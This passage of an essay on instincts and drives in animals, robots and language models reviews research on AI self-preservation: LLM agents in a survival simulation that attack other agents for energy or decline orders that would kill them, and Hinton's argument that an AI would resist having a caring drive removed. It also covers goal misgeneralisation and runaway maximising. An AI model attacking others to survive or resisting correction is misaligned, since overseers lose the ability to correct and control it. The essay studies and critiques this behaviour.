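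This seems to be evidence that post-training produced the unease, but that training also made the model gloomier and less exuberant on neutral prompts, so the change was not specific to threats. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training it not to flatter users or respond with hostility may have had this effect. The earlier version described itself as an AI assistant made by Anthropic, so its calm reply probably imitated how such assistants talk and doesn't simply reflect human attitudes to death. A better test of a survival preference would compare what the two versions do when a threat affects only them.

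### A state without a lasting mood

The emotion vectors seem to track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad even while reading a joke a minute later. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a signal that stayed active throughout a character's turns, even when the character was talking about something else. Their best candidate did well on their own test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

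A language model could have a lasting emotional state, because it can look back at earlier parts of a conversation and might reconstruct an emotion whenever it becomes relevant. Such a state would differ from the loneliness of the robot Kismet, a single number that rose while nobody was there. It would also differ from hunger, because a model's "desperate" vector doesn't measure any bodily shortage.

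The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on these internal representations. They don't claim that the model feels anything or try to answer whether an AI system could. Their experiments measured only internal numbers and behaviour, so the results would be the same whether or not the model feels anything.

### Agents that can starve

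In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares, where they had to gather energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt described these rules and the available actions, which included sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents for their energy, but it did not tell the agents to survive.

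The researchers tested eight models, in versions dating from October 2024 to May 2025. In one experiment, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned it that the poison in its way would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
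|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing figures come from the trials without the game sentence. When a safe route to the treasure existed, GPT-4o mini obeyed the order half the time, and every other model always obeyed it.

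Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival instincts, but only GPT-4o clearly both fought for energy and avoided poison, as a model with a general instinct to preserve itself should. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials yet always crossed the poison when ordered to, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami also state that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

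The poison experiment is also hard to interpret because the agents that stayed back may have been refusing an impossible task. Obedient agents advanced between 6 and 7 squares on average, compared with about 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them partway. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had the same reason to refuse. A route that let the agent deliver the treasure and then die would separate the two motives, because an agent that valued survival only as a means would take it.

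The wording of the prompts also matters. They described agents as able to "die" and "kill", listed their descendants and included a request for their "thoughts and feelings", which is the vocabulary of a survival story. One agent wrote about keeping its "colony" viable, although the published instructions don't mention a colony. Agents also reproduced without being told to, but "reproduce" was on the short list of available actions.

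In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami tried milder phrases for killing and found similar behaviour. In the main experiment, however, adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. They interpret this as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because the added sentence changed the kind of story the agent was in but not its energy or prospects. By contrast, calling a starving animal's situation a game would not make the animal less hungry.

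Even this drop may be partly due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, with GPT-4o's attacks falling from five to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least this unevenly between the two conditions about 8% of the time.

### Too much of a good thing

Animals need to know when to stop eating as well as when to start. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep a quantity near a target instead of pushing it higher and higher. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes then pushed the quantity up or down. If the quantity was already too high, the model only had to wait for it to fall.

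Both models usually succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often began well and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to the target for about 40 steps, then continued adding to the second even as it rose. The second quantity ended 227 above its target.

In another, far more extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming more than 300 units at a time. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target. An agent trained with a reward for reducing a drive would have lost reward by overshooting like this.

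The models also had trouble dividing their effort between two goals when more of each was always better but each extra unit was worth less than the last. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting ten units fairly evenly at each step, but by step 11 it was putting all ten into the first goal, and it ended one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint in the prompt to balance the goals improved performance, so the prompt's wording explains some of the failures. Even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

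Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as the behaviour of a runaway optimiser, a system that pursues one measure at the expense of everything else. They suggest that models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, that training may have added up different goals in a way that made it acceptable to neglect one, and that a model may copy its own recent actions. The last explanation fits the run with 15, 20, 25 and 30, which looks like a number pattern that a text predictor would continue. Researchers could test it by removing the record of past moves, which the models didn't need for the task, and seeing whether the runaway behaviour stopped.

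The paper gives examples of different kinds of failure but no overall failure rates. The results also reveal little about hunger or fear, because the quantities were only numbers in a conversation and nothing in the model depended on them. They do show that a model can follow an instruction to keep something in balance for dozens of steps without anything as dependable as an animal's sense of being full.

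### Animals and ghosts

If human writing supplied these models with self-protective behaviour, pretraining did part of what evolution does for animals. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar comparison in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). A newborn zebra can run within minutes, whereas a network with random connections controlling the same muscles would only twitch. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it also gives a language model a head start that reinforcement learning can build on.

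Yet Karpathy thinks language models are a different kind of thing from animals. He compares them to ghosts, imperfect statistical copies of what people have written. His essay was a reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who objects that these models depend on finite, biased human data instead of learning from their own experience. Karpathy accepts that animals don't learn this way, but he sees no practical alternative because he doesn't expect anyone to rerun evolution.

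Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, noted that evolution provides emotions as well as skills. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared emotions to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

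Sutskever also finds it mysterious how evolution gave people desires for abstract things. It is fairly easy to imagine genes linking the smell of food to a reward, because a smell is a chemical signal. It is much harder to see how genes could make someone care about her social standing, which her brain has to work out from many conversations and glances. A language model gets its concept of social standing, like its concept of death, from text, but having a concept of something doesn't amount to wanting it.

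The comparison between training and evolution is weakest for fear. Natural selection favoured animals that acted to stay alive, whereas pretraining rewards accurate prediction equally whether the text shows someone pleading for their life or calmly accepting death. A language model learns about fear from the writing of people who inherited it, so after pretraining it has something closer to a detailed knowledge of human instincts than to an instinct of its own. Later training could change that if it rewarded agents for avoiding interruption.

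## How each kind of response holds up in unfamiliar situations

Imagine a household robot whose skin makes its hand withdraw whenever the pressure on the hand gets too high. While wiping the worktop, the robot rests this hand on a glass hob that somebody switched off a minute ago. The hob is hot enough to melt the hand's covering, but it presses on the hand no harder than a table would.

This kitchen is only an illustration. The table shows what five designs would probably do in it, assuming each robot has a camera, and a thermometer and pressure sensors in its hand.

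| What the design brings to the kitchen | What it detects | What the hand does | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed trigger: withdraw from high pressure | Light contact | Stays on the hob | Nothing |
| A need: keep the hand's temperature in range | The hand heating up | Tries movements until one cools it | Which movement helped and, later, to keep off the hob |
| A learned danger estimate | Any likeness to scenes that preceded earlier damage | Keeps away only if the hob looks like one of them | To avoid hobs, if the program records the burn as damage |
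| An inherited starting point from simulated evolution | Cues that predicted harm to its ancestors | Withdraws if heat was one of their dangers | Nothing if its network is fixed, otherwise perhaps quickly |
| A concept taken from text | A warning light, or a pan steaming nearby | Lifts off if the model notices in time and controls the arm | Nothing lasting, unless it stores a note or trains further |

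The robot with a need can respond to heat it has never met before, but only because its designers fitted a thermometer and listed temperature among its needs. A robot with a fixed rule would also need a thermometer to detect the heat. Given one, an engineer could write a rule that withdraws the hand above 60°C. The robot with the rule would move its hand at once, whereas the robot with a need might have to try several movements before one worked.

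The language model starts with the most information, since people have written a great deal about burns. But a hob that has just stopped glowing looks much like a cold one, so the model would need to detect the heat quickly in some other way. Its developers would also have to make protecting the hand part of its task.

Bertoni encountered this problem with her simulated Thymio robot. Its reflex against falling relied on ground sensors at the front, so the robot went over the edge when the controller drove it backwards. Bertoni added sensors at the back and sides, but the robot still fell sometimes because it detected an edge only at the last moment and the push away from it could be too weak or too brief.

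Bertoni's heat reflex used a temperature sensor, but it didn't properly protect a robot that backed into a hot area. She had assumed that the robot would enter forwards, and a single temperature reading shows that a place is hot but not where the heat is coming from. A kitchen robot with one thermometer in its palm could have the same trouble deciding which way to move its hand. Bertoni doesn't report how often the failures she describes occurred.

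### Red rods and brown bottles

Animal instincts have similar gaps. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an animal reacting to a sign stimulus ignores the rest of the situation, even the parts its senses can detect. He cites experiments in which robins defending a territory attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed robin too young to have a red breast.

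An unfamiliar object can also set off two instincts at once. When Tinbergen offered herring gulls a bright red, egg-shaped piece of wood, its shape made them start to sit on it and its colour made them peck at it. A gull would begin to sit, stop to peck and begin again. If it managed to settle, the colour no longer had any effect and the feel of the wooden egg kept it there.

Some artificial objects trigger an instinctive response more strongly than the natural object does. Ethologists call them supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks, for example, beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull.

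Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test with a related species. In one experiment, chicks pecked the rod an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds and an ordinary model of an adult's head 10.4 times. In another, the averages were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chicks in the second experiment pecked often at almost everything, so they may have been close to their maximum rate.

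Ross-Smith also gave the ordinary head one feature of the rod at a time:

| Feature added to the head | Pecks in 30 seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | – |
| White stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Red colour | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Extra length | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 0.1 |

The four increases add up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the 10.5 that separated the rod from the ordinary head. The chick responds as if it were adding up points for each feature. It can therefore still respond to a parent whose red spot is small or faint, because other features make up for it. But the total isn't capped at what a real parent could reach, so a painted stick can score higher than a gull.

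Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might resemble a parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. Chicks also preferred food that was red, thin or striped, so they may be drawn to the rod by a preference that evolved for feeding. She couldn't rule out that its appeal is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

The best-known mistake of this kind outside a laboratory involves a jewel beetle in Western Australia. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that males were trying to mate with discarded short beer bottles called stubbies. They suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted the beetles, whose wing cases reflect light similarly. According to the American radio station KUNC (2013), the two biologists then put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour.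 Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the biologists removed it.

The experiment used only four bottles, but the beetles were strikingly persistent. One stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, calls the beetles' drive to mate with bottles "supernormal". Today's stubbies are presumably less attractive to the beetles, but only because the bottles have changed and are now mostly darker and lack the bumps.

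Learned responses can have this bias too. Suppose an animal gets food for pecking at an orange light and nothing for pecking at a yellow one. It may later peck most at a light redder than the orange one, even though that light has never brought it food. Psychologists call this peak shift, and Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider it essentially the same as the response to a supernormal stimulus. A robot that had learned to tell a glowing hob from a yellow lamp might likewise react most strongly to a deep red cushion.

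### The price of a false alarm

A trigger that sometimes misfires may still be worth having. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the two biologists interviewed explains that an occasional mating error does a male little harm because sperm takes few resources to produce, whereas reproduction takes much more from a female. A male that courts anything brown and shiny will waste some effort but miss few females. The bottles made the error more harmful because the beetles stayed on them, and ants dragged some of the beetles away and killed them.

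The same reasoning applies to danger and can be made exact. Let p be the probability of harm if the robot leaves its hand where it is, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of withdrawing. If withdrawing always prevents the harm, staying costs p × H on average and withdrawing costs C. The robot should therefore withdraw when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the harm means a loss of 1,000 units and withdrawing a loss of 10, the threshold for withdrawing is a risk of 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Suppose the robot faces a 2% risk a hundred times. Withdrawing every time loses 1,000 units in total, compared with about 2,000 for staying every time. Withdrawing is the better policy even though about 98 of the hundred withdrawals are unnecessary, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't show that a fear response is faulty. If withdrawing prevented the harm only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%.

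The trouble comes when the costs change and the threshold stays at 1%:

| Situation | Cost of harm | Cost of withdrawing | Right threshold | Risk this time | What the 1% rule does | Average loss from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 5% | Withdraws | None |
| The hand wears a cheap glove that takes the damage | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% | Withdraws | 5 |
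| The hand is steadying someone on the stairs | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5% | Withdraws | 150 |
| The hand is holding hot oil near a child | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Stays | 40 |

On the stairs, for example, withdrawing leads to a loss of 200, while staying leads to an average loss of only 50 (5% of 1,000). The robot estimates the danger to its hand correctly but still makes the wrong choice by withdrawing.

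The designs differ in how well they adjust. A pressure threshold combines the risk and both costs in one number, so the robot can't detect when one of them has changed. In Lipton and colleagues' method, the designer fixes the weight of fear before training. A homeostatic agent can adjust to changes in its own needs. When starving, for instance, it can accept a risk for a meal that it would refuse when nearly full. But it will ignore a child beside the hob unless the designer includes the child's safety in its reward. A language model can take account of a new cost described in a single sentence, though it still needs a good estimate of the risk.

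### The right skills and the wrong goal

A trained agent can also fail because it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for a goal that its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that fails this way earns little of the intended reward, and it behaves more as if it were pursuing some other reward than as if it had no goal. A robot that bumped into walls in a new kitchen would be showing a failure of ability instead.

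One of their agents played CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it and went skilfully to the end. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and seems to have been easier to learn than finding coins.

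In a related test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes was offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had mattered more than shape. The agent could not have learned from its training which of these features the designers had in mind.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An animal that overeats where food is plentiful makes a similar mistake, because it keeps pursuing something that was once scarce.

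Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, but people care more about food and love, which used to go along with having descendants. The male beetle's taste for brown, shiny surfaces works the same way. In the kitchen, a robot trained only on hobs that glow when hot could learn to avoid the glow instead of the heat. It would then reach around a red tea towel and put its hand on a hot hob that doesn't glow.

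Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one. They also found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted reward had learned to value a particular location. A robot's danger estimate might similarly fail to match its movements, so a low fear reading wouldn't guarantee that its next action would be safe.

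Varied training helps if the right features vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in many ways, which taught the agent to get past obstacles but not to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

### Training for the worst case

Training can easily fail to correct mistakes that occur only in rare situations. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end misses that coin but collects the other 999, so it averages 9.99 points out of a possible 10. Training for a high average score puts little pressure on the agent to change.

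*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an alternative, which is to minimise the largest expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 0 in 999 levels and 10 in the other one. A program that tries to minimise its largest expected regret would have to account for that level, however rare it was.

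The researchers proved that a policy can come close to the best possible average reward and still misgeneralise, but that this can't happen when training comes close to minimising the largest regret. They tested both approaches in computer-generated grid worlds. Agents trained for high average reward on randomly varied worlds still pursued the wrong goal. Existing methods that select training worlds by regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

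This is promising for safety, since serious dangers are usually rare. A kitchen with a hot but dark hob would get attention in training even if it were one simulated kitchen in a thousand. But the method can't create regret about a danger that the simulation leaves out. If none of the simulated surfaces ever got hot, nothing in the training would teach the robot about heat.

### How often does learned caution fail?

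The agents in these tests lost only points, and there is much less evidence on how learned protective behaviour holds up when conditions change. Grbic and Risi's study of a transferable instinct network is one of the closer tests, though it dates from 2021. Its agents typically collided about once in every 106 attempts at the new button-pressing task. That is good for agents that were still learning, but the hazards had only moved and looked the same to the sensors. The hot hob is a harder test because it is a new kind of danger.

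More recently, Sanchez and colleagues tested an agent that showed anxiety-like caution when its fear threshold was low. They used a single simulated pavement, so their results don't show what the agent would do on another street. They do point out that the agent may avoid the wrong scenes, because it and its fear network learn separate representations of images, and scenes that are similar in one may not be similar in the other.

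Usai and Rizzo's evidence that their controller generalises comes only from simulation. In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, GPT-4o was less aggressive when told it was playing a game. If that drop wasn't due to chance, a change of wording can alter a language model's behaviour even when the danger stays the same.

Safety is particularly hard to judge from a small number of trials. A robot that burns its hand on 1% of hot hobs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them unharmed (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). It would take about 300 trials without a burn to make a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely. If each burn counts as a loss of 1,000, a 1% failure rate means an average loss of 10 per hob, as much as withdrawing every time.

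### Do innate drives generalise better than programmed ones?

Man and Damasio's argument for self-preserving robots suggests the broader claim that innate drives generalise better than programmed responses. That could explain why a hungry fox copes better with unfamiliar situations than a robot vacuum cleaner does. But the fox can also get food in many ways and keeps learning, and either of these differences could also be the reason.

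Whether a response evolved or was programmed seems, by itself, to explain little about how well it holds up in unfamiliar situations. The beetle's attraction to bottles evolved and Bertoni's reflexes were programmed, yet both failed when a simple assumption behind them stopped being true. An inherited start can even hinder learning, as it did slightly when Shuvaev and colleagues' digit network had to learn to recognise clothes.

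The situations that shaped the response matter more. Natural selection has tested animals' instincts on enormous numbers of individuals, including in droughts and hard winters that a programmer might not think of. But it can't prepare an animal for something its ancestors never met, such as a glass bottle, whereas a programmer can write a rule about hot hobs before any robot has touched one.

Drives have an advantage over reflexes, whether they evolved or were programmed, because they can be satisfied in different ways. A robot that needs to keep its hand cool could lift it, turn off the hob or use a cloth, while a reflex offers one movement. Keramati and Gutkin's agents have this flexibility even though people wrote their needs as formulas. Comparing an evolved drive with a programmed reflex therefore changes both the origin and the type of response, and flexibility could account for the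 whole difference.

Flexibility also carries a risk. A robot rewarded for a low temperature reading might learn to keep a wet sponge over the thermometer while the rest of its hand melted. A reflex is too limited to find that solution. The safety of flexible behavior depends on the goal it serves, as the agent that collected useless keys also shows.

Continued learning can correct a response that begins badly. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish that grew up alone and courted objects as simple as a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among other fish courted only live females and ignored even accurate models. But both kinds of male attacked crude imitations of a rival, so experience had made courtship more selective without changing what triggered attacks. Ross-Smith's gull chicks also pecked at a wide range of things at first and quickly adjusted with experience.

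But learning may not carry over even within one animal. Babies who judge a gap well when sitting have to learn again when crawling. A robot also has to survive its first mistake to learn from it, and a fixed rule about heat would improve its chances. Learning could then refine the rule, for instance by allowing the robot to touch a warm plate. Combining the rule with learning seems more sensible than choosing one, provided that learning can't easily switch the rule off.

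No direct comparison separates these effects. Grbic and Risi compared agents with and without an evolved instinct, and Man and colleagues compared networks with and without something resembling vulnerability, but neither experiment compared an evolved drive with a programmed one that had the same flexibility and opportunity to learn. A full comparison would need eight kinds of robot, covering every combination of evolved or programmed origin, fixed or flexible means, and learning switched on or off. All eight would need the same sensors, and the evolved and programmed versions would have to draw on the same known dangers. Researchers could then present hazards that were new to all of the robots and count injuries and unnecessary withdrawals. At 300 trials for each kind, the experiment would take 2,400 trials, which is easy in simulation but would put heavy wear on physical robot hands.

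## Proposals to build caring instincts into AI

Some researchers want AI systems to have instincts that protect people. In August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give their models "maternal instincts". Two months earlier, he had put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humanity at 10% to 20% (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

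### The mother and the baby

Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, which are instrumental drives in Omohundro's sense. He also expects AI to become too intelligent for people to dominate. He therefore looked for examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and said the only one we have is a baby controlling its mother.

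A baby can influence her mother but doesn't control her. Her crying can get her mother out of bed, but it can't stop her mother from taking her to be vaccinated. The mother does what she thinks is best for the baby, and often overrides what the baby wants. People cared for by an AI with similar instincts might be safe and well fed but have little say in how they lived.

It also isn't the only case. According to Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier pointed out on Twitter that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. But employees need their salaries and are only somewhat smarter than their bosses, whereas Hinton worries about a much wider gap.

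Hinton's next premise is that a mother's instincts give the baby its influence. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that many women don't feel an immediate connection with their babies and that the bond often develops over time. This is a good objection to a ready-made instinct, but an instinct can include learning, as monkeys' fear of snakes does. Hinton himself mentioned that mothers also feel social pressure to care for their children. If care depends on experience and social pressure, it is harder to build into AI, because developers may have to find substitutes for those too.

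He then proposes that developers give AI something similar, and argues that most AI systems with a maternal instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because "they don't want us to die". If someone offered a mother a pill that would stop her caring whether her baby lived, she would refuse it because she would still care when she made the choice.

This is the strongest part of Hinton's argument, but it depends on the mother caring about her baby. People take drugs to suppress their appetite, so having a drive doesn't always mean wanting to keep it. A mother who only disliked the sound of crying could take the pill or put in earplugs. The argument also applies equally to mistaken goals. An AI that cared about people looking happy, whether or not they were, would have the same reason to resist correction.

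### Guardrails as instincts

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of an approach LeCun calls "objective-driven AI". In his description, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, developers would hardwire AI systems to act only to complete the objectives people gave them, within guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy essential. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of his simpler guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun calls these hardwired objectives the AI equivalent of instincts and drives.

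The knife rule resembles Digit 5's scripted crouch. If the rule is a strict limit, no reward for chopping onions would justify swinging the knife near a child. Lipton and colleagues' fear penalty is weaker in this respect, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Submission and empathy are much harder to specify, and they can conflict. If a man who has been drinking tells his household robot to bring him his car keys, submission requires the robot to fetch them, but empathy for him and for other people on the road requires it to refuse. A robot that puts submission first is close to the obedient machine that Hinton thinks people won't be able to keep, while one that puts empathy first is closer to the caring mother he proposes as a model for AI.

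LeCun also observes that parental instincts spill over to other species, so that people protect and befriend helpless animals they might otherwise eat. This offers some hope that a machine could care about beings unlike itself. But such care does not always protect the animal, since a farmer who bottle-feeds an orphaned lamb may still send it to slaughter later.

### Does care need chemistry?

According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology behind care, because human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The site adds that people use the mother metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering answer to how to control AI.

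The best reply is that if a hormone contributes to care by changing what an animal notices and learns, a program might produce the same changes with numbers. Man and colleagues' network, for example, adjusted its own learning rate. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what the hormones do, which researchers have studied closely in mice.

When a mouse pup is separated from the nest, it makes distress calls too high for people to hear. Experienced mothers find the pup and carry it back, but most females that have never had pups ignore the calls at first. Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (2015), tested whether the hormone oxytocin helps such females learn to respond. They gave some of the females oxytocin and others salt water, and recorded how many retrieved at least one pup.

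| Living conditions and treatment | When counted | Retrieved with oxytocin | Retrieved with salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mother and her litter, injection | Within 12 hours | 20 of 36 (56%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| Alone, injection | After 6 days | 9 of 19 (47%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| With a mother and her litter, infusion into the left auditory cortex | Within 12 hours | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

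The females given salt water usually learned too, but generally needed at least two days with the family. Females living alone met pups only during the tests, so the hormone can help even without a mother to watch.

Marlin and colleagues also recorded from cells in the left auditory cortex. In inexperienced females, a pup's call triggered signals that excited these cells and others that inhibited them, but the two were poorly matched. In mothers and experienced females, these signals rose and fell together, and the cells fired reliably at particular moments in the call. Playing calls while supplying oxytocin brought the signals into balance in inexperienced females.

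Once a mouse had learned to retrieve pups, drugs that blocked oxytocin receptors in this area had no statistically significant effect on retrieval. With one of the drugs, the average retrieval rate fell from 96% to 80% in a test of only eight mice, so a modest effect is possible. But the mice still retrieved most pups, which suggests that oxytocin matters much more for learning the response than for carrying it out.

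*Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* reports that the brain region that produces oxytocin did not respond directly to pup calls in inexperienced female mice. The region became active during certain experiences of living with a family, at times when abandoned pups would be calling. This timing could pair the calls with oxytocin, an inherited teaching signal, and so teach the mouse that the calls matter.

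Inexperienced female mice can quickly get better at retrieving pups through ordinary experience. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports that they took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day and 73 seconds on the third. Mothers took about 67 seconds on the first day.

So oxytocin works partly by guiding learning, which a computer can also do. This weakens Thagard's objection as far as behaviour is concerned, though it doesn't show that a machine would feel anything for the person it helped. An engineer would also need to know more to copy the mechanism. National Geographic (2015) pointed out that the experiment didn't show how a change in hearing leads to carrying a pup, or whether oxytocin also affects responses to a pup's smell and touch.

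Oxytocin affects more than hearing. Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) report in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset of maternal behavior* that oxytocin helps make pups attractive to rodents that would otherwise avoid them, and that mouse mothers without oxytocin receptors abandon their first litters. A robot that copied only the effect on hearing might notice every cry but still avoid the infant.

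### Pointing at a concept that doesn't exist yet

"A person in need" is much harder to detect than a pup's call, which is a sound that ears can pick up. The category includes a child with a grazed knee, a neighbour who has stopped opening his curtains and a customer about to sign a contract she doesn't understand. These cases have no sound or shape in common, and an AI system can group them together only after learning a great deal about people. Yet a built-in drive has to exist before that learning, or at least be linked to the concept afterwards.

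Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution faced the same problem as AI developers. He imagines developers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can predict before training which parts of its network will represent it, so the developers can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for it. Similarly, genes have to build a brain before it has learned anything, so Turner doubts that they can specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death or about one's family.

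Genes can wire circuits to the senses because nerves from the eye connect to predictable places in the brain. Turner accepts that genes could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. He infers that people come to care about their families through simple inherited mechanisms like this one, combined with learning.

Genes might instead wire a circuit to the place in the brain where a concept usually forms. Turner replies that people blind from birth use parts of their brains very differently from sighted people. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people form the concept of a person would probably miss it in blind people, who also care about others. He put the chance that genes reach several such concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's argument about pecking chicks. Lehrman's argument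 seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because it was about how a behaviour develops and not about whether genes can find a concept.

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that evolution avoids the problem by using a rough substitute. A newly hatched chick has a simple circuit that responds to large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. The chick follows them, learns what they look like, and after that follows only them. If the first large moving thing is a person or a glider, the chick can become attached to that instead. Turner answered that such examples rely on things the animal can sense directly, so they don't show genes finding a hidden concept.

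Both agree that a crude cue can lead to a learned attachment, and disagree mainly about how far this can go. *The heritability of human values* challenges Turner's view with evidence from behaviour genetics. But even if values are partly heritable, genes might influence them indirectly, for instance by making a face detector more sensitive.

Unlike genes, AI developers can examine a network after it has learned. Sofroniew and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5's "afraid" vector this way. Developers could try to find a vector for "a person in need" and then attach a reward to it. But further training might teach the model to produce the rewarded activity without helping anyone.

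### How a crude detector could teach compassion

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out the missing steps in the human brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex and amygdala, and a part with built-in rules, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The built-in part contains crude detectors, such as one that might respond to anything that scuttles like a spider, including a harmless centipede.

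A second mechanism, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns which thoughts tend to accompany the built-in reaction. Suppose the reaction to a scuttling shape has a strength of 1, the predictor's output starts at 0, and each encounter with a spider halves the gap. After three encounters, the output is 0.875. The predictor can then set off the reaction by itself, so a person shudders when told there is a spider behind her. The learning part connects the concept "spider" to the reaction, so the built-in part does not have to identify the concept.

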